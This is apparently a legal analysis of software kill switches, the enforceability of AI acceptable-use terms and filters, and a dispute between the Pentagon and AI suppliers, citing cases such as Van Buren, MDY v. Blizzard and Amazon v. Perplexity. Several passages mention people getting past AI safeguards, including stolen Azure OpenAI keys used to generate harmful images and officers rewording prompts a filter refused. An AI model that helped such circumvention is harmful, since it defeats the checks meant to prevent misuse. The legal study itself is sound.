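ADP successfully used deactivation to collect overdue payments from a dealer, Farrell. ADP's licence said that it still owned the software and could cancel the licence if the customer defaulted. Farrell fell well behind on its payments. On 30 June 1987 ADP warned that it would end service on 8 July unless Farrell paid, and it deactivated the software on 8 July. Farrell then paid what it owed, and ADP promptly turned the software back on.

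Farrell called ADP's deactivation of the software extortion, among other things. The U.S. District Court in Minnesota held that ADP had merely exercised a legal right. The dealers also accused ADP of unlawfully accessing their systems, but they had known about the access and agreed to it.

Some of Farrell's other claims failed for reasons that had little to do with software. Minnesota's trespass statute covered things grown on land, such as timber and hay, and the state did not create a right to sue over computer damage until 1988, after the shutdown. The ruling is therefore good authority that a contract can give a supplier the right to disable software, but weaker authority that a customer could never win on other grounds.

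Four months later, a Missouri supplier, Professional Systems, lost a case that also began with an unpaid bill. Its customer Clayton X-Ray, which sold X-ray machines and film, owed $10,000 of the $42,800 price of a computer system. The system had been faulty for years, and Professional Systems had spent 1,100 hours trying to fix it. Its president then sent an employee to Clayton with a disk. The employee was to say that the programs needed changes, but the disk contained instructions to lock the system on 31 October 1986. That day Clayton lost access to its business records and saw a message to call Professional Systems about its bill.

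In *Clayton X-Ray v. Professional Systems* (1991), the Missouri Court of Appeals found that Professional Systems had no "colorable legal right" to lock Clayton's software, even to collect money that Clayton owed it. The court upheld the jury's award to Clayton of $1,050 in actual damages and $10,000 in punitive damages for the lock-up, along with $60,000 for breach of warranty. It also upheld the supplier's $10,000 judgment for the unpaid balance.

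In *Frank and Sons v. Information Solutions* (1988), a federal court in Oklahoma also ruled against a supplier during a payment dispute. According to later legal commentary, the software contained "drop dead" code that the customer had not known about, and the court ordered the supplier not to use it. The order was preliminary, so it did not finally settle the parties' rights.

In *Werner, Zaroff v. Lewis* (1992), the supplier wanted more work rather than payment for past work. According to the opinion, available on the case-law site Leagle, a law firm that helped clients collect on no-fault insurance claims hired a computer consultant, who wrote its program to stop after a certain number of bills so that the firm would have to call him back. After a trial without a jury, the New York court awarded the firm damages, including punitive damages.

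| Dispute | What the customer knew beforehand | Supplier's contractual right to stop the software | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank and Sons, 1988 | Nothing about the code, by later accounts | Disputed | Preliminary order against the supplier |
| Farrell, 1991 | The licence terms, and eight days' warning | It could cancel the licence on default | Lawful |
| Clayton X-Ray, 1991 | Nothing, and the supplier lied about the disk | None | Actual and punitive damages |
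| Werner, Zaroff, 1992 | Nothing | None | Actual and punitive damages |

### Do disclosure and consent explain the results?

Disclosure and consent each fit all four results, but the cases can't show which matters more. The only supplier that won had warned its customer and had a contractual right to cancel. No supplier gave an honest warning but lacked a right to act, and none had a clear right but kept the code secret.

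The Missouri opinion suggests that a supplier needs a legal right to lock a customer's records, even if it gives notice. The court first said that Professional Systems had no such right, then described the deception that supported punitive damages. If the company had warned Clayton a month earlier, it might have avoided the punitive damages, but it still wouldn't have had a right to lock the records. However, the court had little reason to explain the finding that the company had wrongly interfered with Clayton's property, because the company offered no real argument against it on appeal.

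In the best-known dispute of the period, in 1990, Logisticon dialled in to the system of the cosmetics company Revlon and disabled warehouse software it had written for the company, after Revlon withheld part of a payment. Logisticon said it would restore the software when Revlon paid. According to Gitter's *Self-Help Remedies for Software Vendors* (1993), the shutdown closed operations at two main distribution centres for three days and delayed $20 million of deliveries. The companies settled, so no court decided whether Logisticon was entitled to disable the software.

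Revlon had given Logisticon access to develop and test the software. Gitter thought a customer in Revlon's position could argue that the supplier had broken federal computer crime law by exceeding its permitted access. The supplier could cite much older repossession law, under which courts had excused some creditors who used a trick to get in. In one nineteenth-century case, the creditors had posed as piano tuners to take back a piano. Gitter concluded that suppliers should be able to repossess software only in narrow circumstances.

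Customers have also sued over code that arrived after the sale. In *North Texas Preventive Imaging v. Eisenberg*, the supplier put a time bomb on an update disk to force a medical imaging company into a new licence agreement. According to the trade magazine Control Global, the customer relied on a provision of federal computer crime law aimed mainly at spreading malware. The court held that sending disabling code on a disk could fall within that provision. ABA Journal's *Judge Refuses Class Action Status for Suit Claiming ‘Time Bomb’* describes a later suit over a hidden timer, in which a New York law firm claimed that its management software was designed to fail on 20 March 2006 so that customers would buy upgrades, and that a replacement cost the firm $15,000.

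Unlike all of these, an AI filter leaves the customer's own files and computers untouched. Professional Systems locked Clayton out of its own records, on a computer Clayton had bought, whereas a filter on OpenAI's server only withholds an answer from the Pentagon. Laws against damaging computers or interfering with property therefore give the Pentagon little basis for a claim, and its complaint would be about the contract.

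The filter also blocks only some uses, and the customer can know about it from the start. The law doesn't normally treat a product's known limitations as sabotage. But if the supplier secretly added a new restriction after signing, the Pentagon could compare it to the update disk in *Eisenberg*. A supplier that wants to tighten its filters later would be safer with a contract that allows such changes and requires it to announce them.

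### UCITA's rules for self-help

In the 1990s, lawyers who draft model state laws tried to settle when suppliers could use electronic self-help. They first proposed a new part of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC) for software. The American Law Institute, one of the two sponsors, withdrew, and in 1999 the other sponsor approved the text as a separate model statute, the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA).

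The original UCITA allowed electronic self-help under strict conditions. The customer had to agree separately to a term authorising it, and the supplier had to give 15 days' notice and describe the alleged breach. A supplier could not use self-help if it had reason to know that the shutdown would cause substantial harm to public health or safety, or grave harm to the public interest. A supplier that wrongly shut off the software could owe the customer compensation for lost business.

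Many business customers thought these protections inadequate because a company could go bankrupt before a judge ruled the shutdown wrongful. Virginia and Maryland enacted UCITA in 2000, but no other state followed, and several passed laws to protect their residents from it. The drafters banned self-help in mass-market transactions in 2000 and in all transactions in 2002. The full ban came too late to win wider adoption, and the sponsor stopped promoting UCITA in 2003.

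UCITA treated built-in limits more favourably than shutdowns. A separate section covered "automatic restraints", such as code that enforces a limit on the number of users. A supplier entitled to enforce a limit on use could include such a restraint if the contract authorised it, or if the restraint only prevented uses inconsistent with the contract. The supplier could not use this section to lock customers out of their own information.

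OpenAI's arrangement would fit these rules awkwardly. A filter that blocks lawful targeting requests doesn't prevent a breach if the contract permits all lawful purposes. OpenAI would need a term that authorised the filter, and even then the Pentagon could argue that OpenAI had no limit on use to enforce. Federal law governs the Pentagon's contracts, so UCITA doesn't apply, but even UCITA, which was widely criticised for favouring suppliers, tied most technical limits to the contract.

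### When the government gets around the code

These cases concern suppliers that stopped their customers. The Pentagon might also get around a supplier's limit, and the supplier would then need a legal claim against the US government. Sovereign immunity bars suits against the United States unless Congress has consented. Congress has allowed suits over contracts and copyright infringement, with limits on each.

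*Blueport v. United States* (2008) shows how little protection a technical limit may have. Mark Davenport, an Air Force sergeant, wrote a program for managing personnel data on his own time and shared it with colleagues, giving each version an expiry date. The Air Force came to depend on the program and asked for its source code. He refused and later transferred his rights to a company, Blueport, which offered the Air Force a licence. The Air Force instead had a contractor change the program so that it kept working past its expiry date.

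Blueport sued the government for copyright infringement and, under section 1201, for breaking a technical lock. The Federal Circuit held that it couldn't hear either claim. Congress lets copyright owners sue the government, but not over work by a government employee who was in a position to influence the government's use of it. Davenport had been in that position, and Blueport had no better rights than he did. The section 1201 claim failed because Congress had never allowed such claims against the United States.

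An AI supplier could avoid the first problem because its engineers aren't government employees, but it would still face the second. If the Pentagon bypassed a filter, the supplier could not sue the government under section 1201, even if the filter clearly protected a copyrighted work. The supplier would have to show a breach of contract or an infringement, such as unauthorised copying of the model.

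Section 1201(e) also exempts "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, information security, or intelligence activity" by federal, state or local officials, or by people working under a government contract. Information security here means finding and fixing weaknesses in government computers.

Because sovereign immunity already protects the government itself, the exemption probably matters most to contractors and individual officials. An intelligence analyst who got past a filter during an authorised investigation would have a strong case for the exemption. A logistics officer who did so to plan fuel deliveries would not obviously be covered. Targeting falls between them, since it uses intelligence but serves an attack. An unlawful surveillance programme shouldn't qualify, because nobody could lawfully authorise it. But the supplier's hardest disputes with the Pentagon concern lawful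 uses, so the requirement of lawful authorisation would seldom help the supplier.

### When a technical control becomes part of the deal

A supplier has a stronger case if it proves that the government's permission depended on the technical control. Bitmanagement, a German company, made software for viewing 3D scenes. The US Navy bought licences through a reseller and wanted to install the program across its network. Bitmanagement allowed this on the understanding that the Navy would use tracking software to limit how many people could run the program at once. The Navy put the program on hundreds of thousands of computers but did not make the tracking work properly.

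Bitmanagement and the Navy had no written contract with each other. In *Bitmanagement v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit held that their dealings had created an implied licence to make the copies, but only on condition that the Navy used the tracker. It wouldn't have made sense for Bitmanagement to agree without the tracker, because the company would have had no way to limit use of a program installed so widely. The Navy had broken the condition, so its copying was infringement.

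OpenAI could similarly argue that its permission depended on the safeguards it had publicly relied on to enforce its red lines. A written contract makes this argument harder, because courts are reluctant to imply a condition that conflicts with what the parties wrote. The argument would be strongest if the Pentagon copied the model onto its own machines and ran it without the filters. If officers only found a way to get forbidden answers from OpenAI's server, OpenAI might struggle to identify any copying that infringed its rights.

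Winning might not bring much money either. Bitmanagement asked for about $86 million. The trial court awarded $154,400 in 2022, based on the price the parties would have agreed to for the Navy's actual use, and the Federal Circuit upheld the award in January 2025. The statute that allows copyright claims against the United States provides only for compensation, so a court could not have ordered the Navy to remove the program. A supplier that wanted to prevent a use would therefore receive only money, even if it won.

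### One refusal under three contracts

The legal consequences of the officer's request for a ranked list of vehicles would depend on the contract. In this example, the request is lawful and a human will check the list. The supplier objects to models directing autonomous weapons, and its filter blocks the request because it can't detect whether anyone will check the list.

If the contract gives the supplier discretion over its safeguards, the supplier has probably not breached it. The filter made a mistake by the supplier's own standards, since a human would have checked the list, but a supplier using its discretion will sometimes make mistakes. To show a breach, the Pentagon would need evidence of bad faith or a more specific promise elsewhere in the contract. If the statement of work required the system to "support target prioritisation", for example, a court would have to decide whether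 the supplier could use its discretion to withhold one of the main things it had sold.

If the contract permits all lawful purposes and doesn't mention safeguards, either side could win. The supplier would argue that it gave permission and sold the model as it was, with filters the Pentagon knew about. The Pentagon would argue that it had paid for a system to do military work. The supplier seems more likely to win if the filter was already blocking similar requests before the parties signed. The Pentagon's case improves if the filter was added later, or if the model had ranked vehicles for months and then stopped. Either side could also cite the parties' past conduct. If the Pentagon had accepted such refusals for a year, it would be harder for it to claim that the contract forbade them.

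If the contract forbids refusals based on the supplier's policies, as GSA's March draft did, the supplier has breached it by blocking the request. No law required the block, and the filter enforced the supplier's own view of autonomous weapons. Good intentions would not be a defence. An acceptable use policy would not be one either, because the draft took precedence over the supplier's own terms.

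The Pentagon would still have to prove what blocked the request. The draft would have helped, because it required the system to summarise its decision points and to give reasons when it sent a request to a different model. The remedies it spelled out would have helped less. The government could have suspended the system until the supplier fixed the problem, but that would not have given an officer the answer they needed. The supplier would have had to pay shutdown costs only if the agency ended the contract because the model broke GSA's rules against bias. For a refusal, the government would have had to rely on the general law of breach.

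The result could change again if the model itself refused, because the draft did not require retraining. An agency could have paid for a customised version that refused less, and under the draft the government would have owned the custom work. But a supplier that expected such a clause and wanted to keep its limits would have had good reason to train them into the model instead of relying on a filter.

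## How have courts treated acceptable use policies?

A supplier that relies on its acceptable use policy instead of filters needs a court to enforce the policy when somebody breaks it. AI suppliers have rarely gone to court over this. Most of the relevant rulings come from disputes over websites and online games, in which companies sued people who broke the rules by copying data or running automated programs. The results depended largely on whether the company had a written term, a technical barrier or both.

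A company in this position usually wants more than a contract claim, because a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, also applies to people who didn't agree, and it carries criminal penalties. To sue under it, a company must show that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation they had, and obtained information, and that the company lost at least $5,000 within a year (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Companies have therefore often argued that a user who breaks their terms no longer has authorisation.

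### An authorised user with a forbidden purpose

The Supreme Court rejected much of that argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had a valid login for a licence-plate database. His department allowed searches only for police work, but he looked up a plate for an acquaintance who had offered him money and was secretly helping the FBI. A jury convicted him under the CFAA.

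The Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA “Exceeds Authorized Access” Issue* (2021) explains that, under the ruling, people exceed their authorised access only if they enter a part of the system that is off limits to them, such as a file or database. The majority called this a "gates-up-or-down" test. Van Buren's password opened the database, so the gate was up, and his reason for searching didn't matter. The majority worried that, on the government's reading, an employee who read the news on a work computer against company policy might be committing a federal crime.

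The analyst who searches phone locations for people at anti-war meetings is in nearly the same position as Van Buren. The analyst has a valid account, so a search that breaks the usage policy only because of its purpose isn't hacking.

Orin Kerr, who had long favoured a narrow reading of the statute, wrote in *The Supreme Court Reins In the CFAA in Van Buren* (2021) that the decision "doesn't answer everything". In a footnote, the majority left open whether only a technical barrier can close a gate or whether a contract or policy can too. It is also unclear how the test would apply to an AI filter. Withholding a whole model from a user looks like a closed gate, but a model that refuses a question, then answers a reworded version, is harder to classify.

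### Three disputes over copied web pages

The data firm hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, using software to copy them in bulk, and sold employers predictions about which of their workers might leave. In 2017, LinkedIn told hiQ to stop and tried to block it, and hiQ sued to keep its access.

In April 2022 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled against LinkedIn on hacking law. It held that scraping public data was not access "without authorization", according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Anyone could open the profiles without a password, so there was no access restriction to enforce. The ruling concerned a preliminary order, so the court assessed who was likely to win and did not finally decide the claim.

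LinkedIn had more success enforcing its written terms. In November 2022 the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's User Agreement by scraping the site, as Neuburger (2022) reported in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn's Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. It also held hiQ liable in contract over fake accounts set up by temporary workers hiQ had hired online, according to ZwillGen's *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). The court left some of hiQ's defences for trial, but the companies settled in December, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

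So a written term can support a court order that ends a forbidden use, even when hacking law provides no remedy. But LinkedIn needed more than five years to get its order, and a surveillance programme could complete most of its work in that time.

Meta lost a similar contract claim in January 2024 because of how it had worded its terms. It had sued Bright Data, a company that sells scraped data and scraping tools, over copying from Facebook and Instagram. Judge Edward Chen, who had also handled the hiQ case, held that Bright Data could break the terms only by scraping while logged in to a Meta account. Courthouse News reported that Meta had no adequate evidence that Bright Data had done so.

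An AI supplier could have the same trouble if its policy binds "users" but the people typing the prompts never signed up with the supplier. Soldiers who reach a model through a contractor's platform may have agreed only to the contractor's rules. The supplier would need a contract term that makes the contractor or the Pentagon responsible for everything done on the platform. It would also need evidence of a breach, which Anthropic could hardly get from Claude Gov.

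X, formerly Twitter, had clearer terms than Meta but still lost to Bright Data in May 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Judge William Alsup of the Northern District of California dismissed X's contract claim over the scraping of public posts because it conflicted with federal copyright law, which leaves control of copying to the copyright owner and allows some copying without permission. X's users, not X, owned most of the copyright in those posts. Alsup also noted that X wanted to stop Bright Data from copying the posts while X sold its own tools for copying them.

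Lawyers call this doctrine conflict preemption. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), a guest post on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, explains that state law, including contract law, can't undercut federal policy. The post describes the ruling as one of very few to apply the doctrine to a website's terms, so other courts may not follow it. X later asked to file a new complaint that it said would cure the defects, according to the Northern District of California's November 2024 order.

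Copyright preemption threatens some AI terms much more than others. A ban on copying a model's answers to train a competing model resembles X's ban on copying posts. A ban on using a model for mass surveillance restricts what the customer does to other people, and copyright law doesn't address that.

### A barrier and a personal warning

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is the best-known case in which getting past a barrier helped turn unwanted use into hacking. Power Ventures ran a website where people could manage several social media accounts together. In December 2008 it began a promotion that, with users' permission, sent invitations to their Facebook friends. Facebook told Power in writing to stop and blocked its connection, but Power got around the block and carried on.

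In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit held that Power violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) only by continuing to access Facebook after receiving its cease-and-desist letter. Before that, Power could reasonably have thought its users' consent was enough. The judges compared Power to someone who wants to fetch a friend's jewellery from a bank. The friend can lend him the key to the safe deposit box, but if he brings a shotgun and the bank throws him out, the friend's consent doesn't entitle him to go back in.

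The court also explained that breaking a website's terms of use can't by itself make someone liable under the CFAA. Neither can merely getting past a block of the kind Facebook used, because a blocked person may not know why the connection failed, or may think the block was meant for somebody else.

An officer whose request fails on a military network may be just as unsure why. A supplier that wanted to rely on *Power Ventures* would therefore have to state plainly that it had withdrawn permission. But if its contract permits every lawful purpose, telling the Pentagon that a lawful search was unauthorised would contradict the contract.

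A barrier with no clear term behind it has done worse, as in Chamberlain's lawsuit over garage door remotes.

### The World of Warcraft bot

In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit considered a written term and a technical barrier separately and found that they had different legal effects. Blizzard ran World of Warcraft, an online game in which players spend many hours building a character. Michael Donnelly wrote Glider, a bot that played the early levels while its user was away. His company, MDY, sold about 120,000 licences for it and earned $3.5 million by September 2008.

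Blizzard prohibited bots in its terms and introduced Warden, software that looked for bots on a player's computer before the player connected to the game and during play. MDY changed Glider so that Warden would not detect it. Blizzard said it had received 465,000 complaints about bots, several thousand of which named Glider. Proskauer's *Ninth Circuit Rules on License Conditions versus Contract Covenants* (2011) recounts that Blizzard also sent lawyers to Donnelly's home to demand that he stop selling the program. Donnelly asked a court to declare that he had not infringed Blizzard's copyright, and Blizzard made claims of its own. The trial court ruled for Blizzard.

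A computer copies a game into its memory whenever somebody plays it, and Blizzard's licence permitted players to make that copy. Blizzard argued that players who used a bot lost this permission, so their copies infringed its copyright, and MDY was liable for helping them.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because the ban on bots was a covenant, not a condition. Reed Smith (2010) defines a covenant as a contractual promise not to act in a certain way, and a condition as something that must be met first. Players who used bots breached their contract with Blizzard but kept their permission to copy the game.

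The court held that breaching a licence infringes copyright only if the breach involves one of the rights copyright gives an owner, such as copying or adapting the work, so Blizzard could not have solved the problem just by calling the ban a condition. A player who adapted the game without permission, which Blizzard's terms also prohibited, could infringe its copyright, but a player who harassed others would only break the contract. Using Glider was more like harassment because it didn't copy or alter the game's software. The judges warned that without this rule, a software company could turn any conduct it disliked into copyright infringement by making its licence conditional on avoiding that conduct.

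The same reasoning would apply to an AI licence granted "on condition that the customer does not conduct mass surveillance". Tracking people doesn't infringe the copyright in a model, so a customer that broke the condition would probably face only a contract claim. Bitmanagement's condition was different because it governed copies that the Navy had made.

Warden gave Blizzard a separate claim under anti-circumvention law, which the court assessed for three elements of the game. Warden did not control access to the code or to the individual images and sounds, because both were on each player's hard drive and players could reach them without passing Warden. It did control access to the third element, the changing world that a player experiences while connected to Blizzard's servers, so MDY had broken the law by selling a program that evaded Warden.

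MDY won on the part of the statute that covers locks against infringement, because Warden stopped bots and using bots didn't infringe copyright. The court sent Blizzard's claim that MDY had wrongly interfered with its player contracts back for trial. Venkat (2010), in *Ninth Circuit’s Mixed Opinion in Glider/WoW Bot Case*, called the ruling mixed, but it was encouraging for suppliers that host their products, because Blizzard's strongest claim rested on the part of the game that existed only on its servers.

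A hosted AI model also works only while the customer is connected, so OpenAI could compare its filters to Warden. But it would have difficulty identifying a copyrighted work that the filters protect. Warden protected a game world that Blizzard's artists had created. US copyright law requires a human author, so a ranked list of vehicles written by a model probably isn't copyrighted. The model's software may be, but the officer already has permission to use it, and the filter withholds only an answer.

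### AI companies go to court

In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group of outsiders in federal court in Virginia over their use of its Azure OpenAI service, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft alleged that the group had no right to use the service and got in with keys stolen from paying customers. The group then allegedly sold access to others, who generated harmful images that the safeguards were meant to prevent. Microsoft's claims included violations of the CFAA and anti-circumvention law.

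The court quickly let Microsoft take control of a website the group used, and in February 2025 Microsoft named four of the accused, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Orders of this kind are weak authority because judges grant them before hearing the other side. The facts were also unusually favourable to Microsoft, since someone using a stolen key has plainly bypassed an access control. The case is therefore a poor guide to a dispute with the Pentagon, which has its own keys.

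*Amazon v. Perplexity* is a harder case, in which customers let an AI agent into their own accounts. Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in the store. Identifying the assistant would have let Amazon block it, but Perplexity declined to do so. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney relied on *Power Ventures* in granting an order against Perplexity, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold about a week later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

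On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled it. The judges concluded that it was the shopper who had accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant sends pictures of the shopper's screen to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but only the shopper's own browser communicates with Amazon. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court considered the assistant a tool, "however advanced". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make shoppers criminals for using an AI browser.

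The court limited its ruling to the facts of the case and wrote that it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). A footnote added that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Goldman, commenting on the same post, asked what this means for the shoppers, whom Amazon might now be able to sue instead.

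Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law, Constantin (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The day before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, and showing users a notice that the agent violated its Conditions of Use. Amazon was now using a technical block together with a contract term, and it didn't need a court's permission for the block.

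Who gains access could matter for military users too. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, if a contractor's software runs on an officer's computer and contacts the supplier directly, the officer is the one who gains access. If the contractor's server sends the requests, the supplier would have a better argument that the contractor gained access.

Reddit and Google have sued scrapers under anti-circumvention law. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies, including SerpApi, in New York. It alleged that the data companies had evaded Google's protections to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results. In December Google sued SerpApi in California, alleging that it had evaded SearchGuard, a system meant to keep automated programs out of Google's search pages.

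Both complaints face a version of X's problem, because much of the copied material belongs to other people. Reddit's users wrote the posts, and Google's search pages contain text and pictures from other websites. Reddit also relies on a barrier that another company built. The allegations show how the plaintiffs hope to extend *MDY*, but they are not rulings, and courts may since have rejected some of them.

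### Are AI terms of use a mirage?

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that policymakers put too much trust in AI companies' terms. California has even passed a law that requires certain responsible use terms to accompany models. Henderson and Lemley write that people break the terms all the time, and that companies had so far suspended some accounts but had not sued anyone for damages or a court order. They think companies have good reason to avoid court, because many of the terms might not be enforceable.

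Henderson and Lemley first argue that copyright mostly doesn't protect a model's weights or its answers because, unlike a program that people write, they lack human authors. An automated training process produces the weights, and the model produces the answers. Without copyright, it is unclear whether the supplier has anything to license.

The supplier can still sue for breach of contract, but the defendant may raise the preemption defence that defeated X. Henderson and Lemley expect the CFAA and anti-circumvention law to offer only limited help. They think terms that forbid customers from building competing models are likely to be even harder to enforce than terms against harmful uses.

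The cases support most of this. *Van Buren* and *Perplexity* make the CFAA a poor way to enforce rules about how authorised users behave. *MDY* shows that breaking a use restriction often doesn't infringe copyright, even when the product is copyrighted, as World of Warcraft was. Microsoft did sue, but against people with stolen keys, so its suit offers little evidence about customers who break the terms.

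The argument is weaker on contract law. LinkedIn won on its terms although it didn't own its users' profiles, and a supplier that hosts its model can sell access to it without having a copyright to license. Meta lost because its terms didn't cover what Bright Data had done, and better wording might fix that. A clear term against mass surveillance, signed by the customer that conducts it, would avoid Meta's problem and most of X's. The supplier would still have to show its own loss, which is hard to value when the people harmed are those under surveillance.

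"Mirage" is therefore too strong a word for a negotiated promise by a known customer, though it fits terms attached to a model that anyone can download. Companies had enforced their terms mainly by suspending accounts, which is a technical limit that doesn't need a court.

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to prohibit, because private terms can also hinder honest research and competition. They accept that this would leave suppliers with even fewer ways to prevent harmful misuse. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) consider going further, with laws that would void problematic terms and penalise companies for accumulating unenforceable ones.

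### What each kind of limit won

| What the company had | Dispute | Contract claim | Hacking or copyright claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy, user with a valid login | *Van Buren*, 2021 | None | Breaking the policy was not hacking |
| Written term, with some blocking of public pages | *hiQ*, 2022 | Breach found; $500,000 and a permanent order by settlement | LinkedIn lost the preliminary ruling on hacking |
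| Written term | *Meta v. Bright Data*, 2024 | Lost; the terms did not cover scraping while logged out | Not decided |
| Written term | *X v. Bright Data*, 2024 | Dismissed; conflict with copyright law | X did not own the posts |
| Barrier, no clear term | Chamberlain, 2004 | None | Lost |
| Barrier against holders of stolen keys | Microsoft, 2024 | Not the main claim | Early orders, including control of a website |
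| Barrier and a personal warning | *Power Ventures*, 2016 | Not decided on appeal | Won, for use after the warning |
| Term and detection software | *MDY*, 2010 | Players breached; claim against the bot's seller sent back for trial | Lost on infringement, won on anti-circumvention |
| Term and barrier | *Perplexity*, 2026 | Added in September 2026 | Lost its preliminary order |
| Barrier around other people's works | Reddit and Google, 2025 | Not the main claim | Complaints filed |

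Every company that won under hacking or anti-circumvention law had some kind of barrier, but several companies with barriers lost. A company won on its written terms only in *hiQ*, where the other company had agreed to them.

A supplier should be cautious about expecting similar results against the Pentagon. Sovereign immunity rules out some of these claims, and the CFAA, like section 1201, has an exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

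The private companies also wrote their own terms and offered everyone the same ones. The Pentagon negotiates its terms, and an any-lawful-use clause may replace the policy the supplier wants to enforce. LinkedIn could cite its rule against scraping, but OpenAI might have to rely on a red line on its website even though its contract allows the use.

The remedies also differ. LinkedIn, Facebook and Amazon mainly wanted a judge to order the other side to stop, but in contract or copyright claims against the US government, a court can usually award only money.

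Secrecy could prevent the court from deciding at all. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), the Pentagon had cancelled a contract for a stealth aircraft, and the manufacturers' defence would have required evidence that was a state secret. The Supreme Court refused to give either side a remedy and left both where they were when they came to court. A dispute over a classified use of an AI model could end the same way. If a filter was blocking the use, the Pentagon would have to go without or find another supplier. If the only limit was a usage policy that the Pentagon was ignoring, the use would continue.

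## What can a customer do when a block gets in its way?

A customer that runs into a filter can ask the supplier for a change or buy from someone else instead of trying to defeat the filter. A government can also bar the supplier from its systems, and it may be able to order the supplier to cooperate. In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government asked for a change, moved its work to other suppliers and excluded the company. The government also threatened to compel Anthropic to cooperate.

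### Asking for a change

The customer can ask the supplier to loosen the block, which takes little effort and often works. Anthropic relaxed the limits that had blocked the CDC, and Google reportedly agreed in advance to help adjust its filters. If the supplier is reluctant, the customer can sometimes buy control of the limit, as the Pentagon did in part with Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

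Ukraine's government asked Musk for Starlink two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army soon depended on it. SpaceX decides where Starlink terminals can connect, and it provided no coverage in Crimea, which Russia had occupied since 2014. In September 2022, when Ukraine was preparing to attack Russian warships there with naval drones, Ukrainian officials asked Musk to extend the coverage. He refused, and later wrote that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk originally said that Musk had switched the coverage off, but Isaacson corrected this because the coverage had never been on.

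Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine that month, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink to be a weapon and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones.

The Pentagon gained some control in June 2023, when it confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they would work. Those terminals still had a technical limit, but the customer now set it. SpaceX presumably still set the limit for the many other terminals.

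In early February 2026, SpaceX used the same power against people who had no contract with it. Russian forces had been getting terminals through intermediaries since at least early 2024, and they later mounted some on attack drones. Working with Ukraine, SpaceX blocked terminals that were not on a Ukrainian list of approved devices. Ukrainian officials said the change badly disrupted Russian communications. Some Ukrainian units that had not registered their terminals reportedly lost service as well.

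The restriction worked because SpaceX ran the network and could check each terminal against a list without having to know how the terminal was being used. An AI supplier can block unapproved accounts in the same way, but the Pentagon's accounts are all approved. The supplier also needs the customer's help to keep such a list, and the Pentagon would have little reason to help block a use it wanted.

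### From switching to exclusion

Anthropic would not give up its last two restrictions, so the Pentagon moved its classified work to other suppliers. Anthropic's lawsuits were about the further step of excluding the company, and neither court that heard them questioned the Pentagon's right to change suppliers.

A customer that switches stops buying the product, and one that excludes the supplier also stops other companies from using the product in their work for that customer. Hegseth's post of 27 February went further and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, the post would have forced a caterer that served an army base and used Claude to plan its menus to give up either the army's business or Claude.

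Government lawyers later described a much narrower ban than the one in Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, from the law firm Wiley, they told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Under that designation, contractors could even use it as a general tool for writing military software. The government also conceded that no statute authorised the wider ban.

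The threat still led more than 100 business customers to contact Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that, if the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 alone. A supplier deciding whether to keep a filter has to weigh losses on this scale as well as the value of the contract in dispute.

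Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Congress requires companies to challenge decisions under one of them in the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore brought two cases over much the same events.

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August 2026. Congress passed the statute in her case, section 3252 of the military procurement laws, when it feared that attackers would reach the Pentagon's networks through its suppliers. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it, or "otherwise subvert" it in order to spy on or degrade it.

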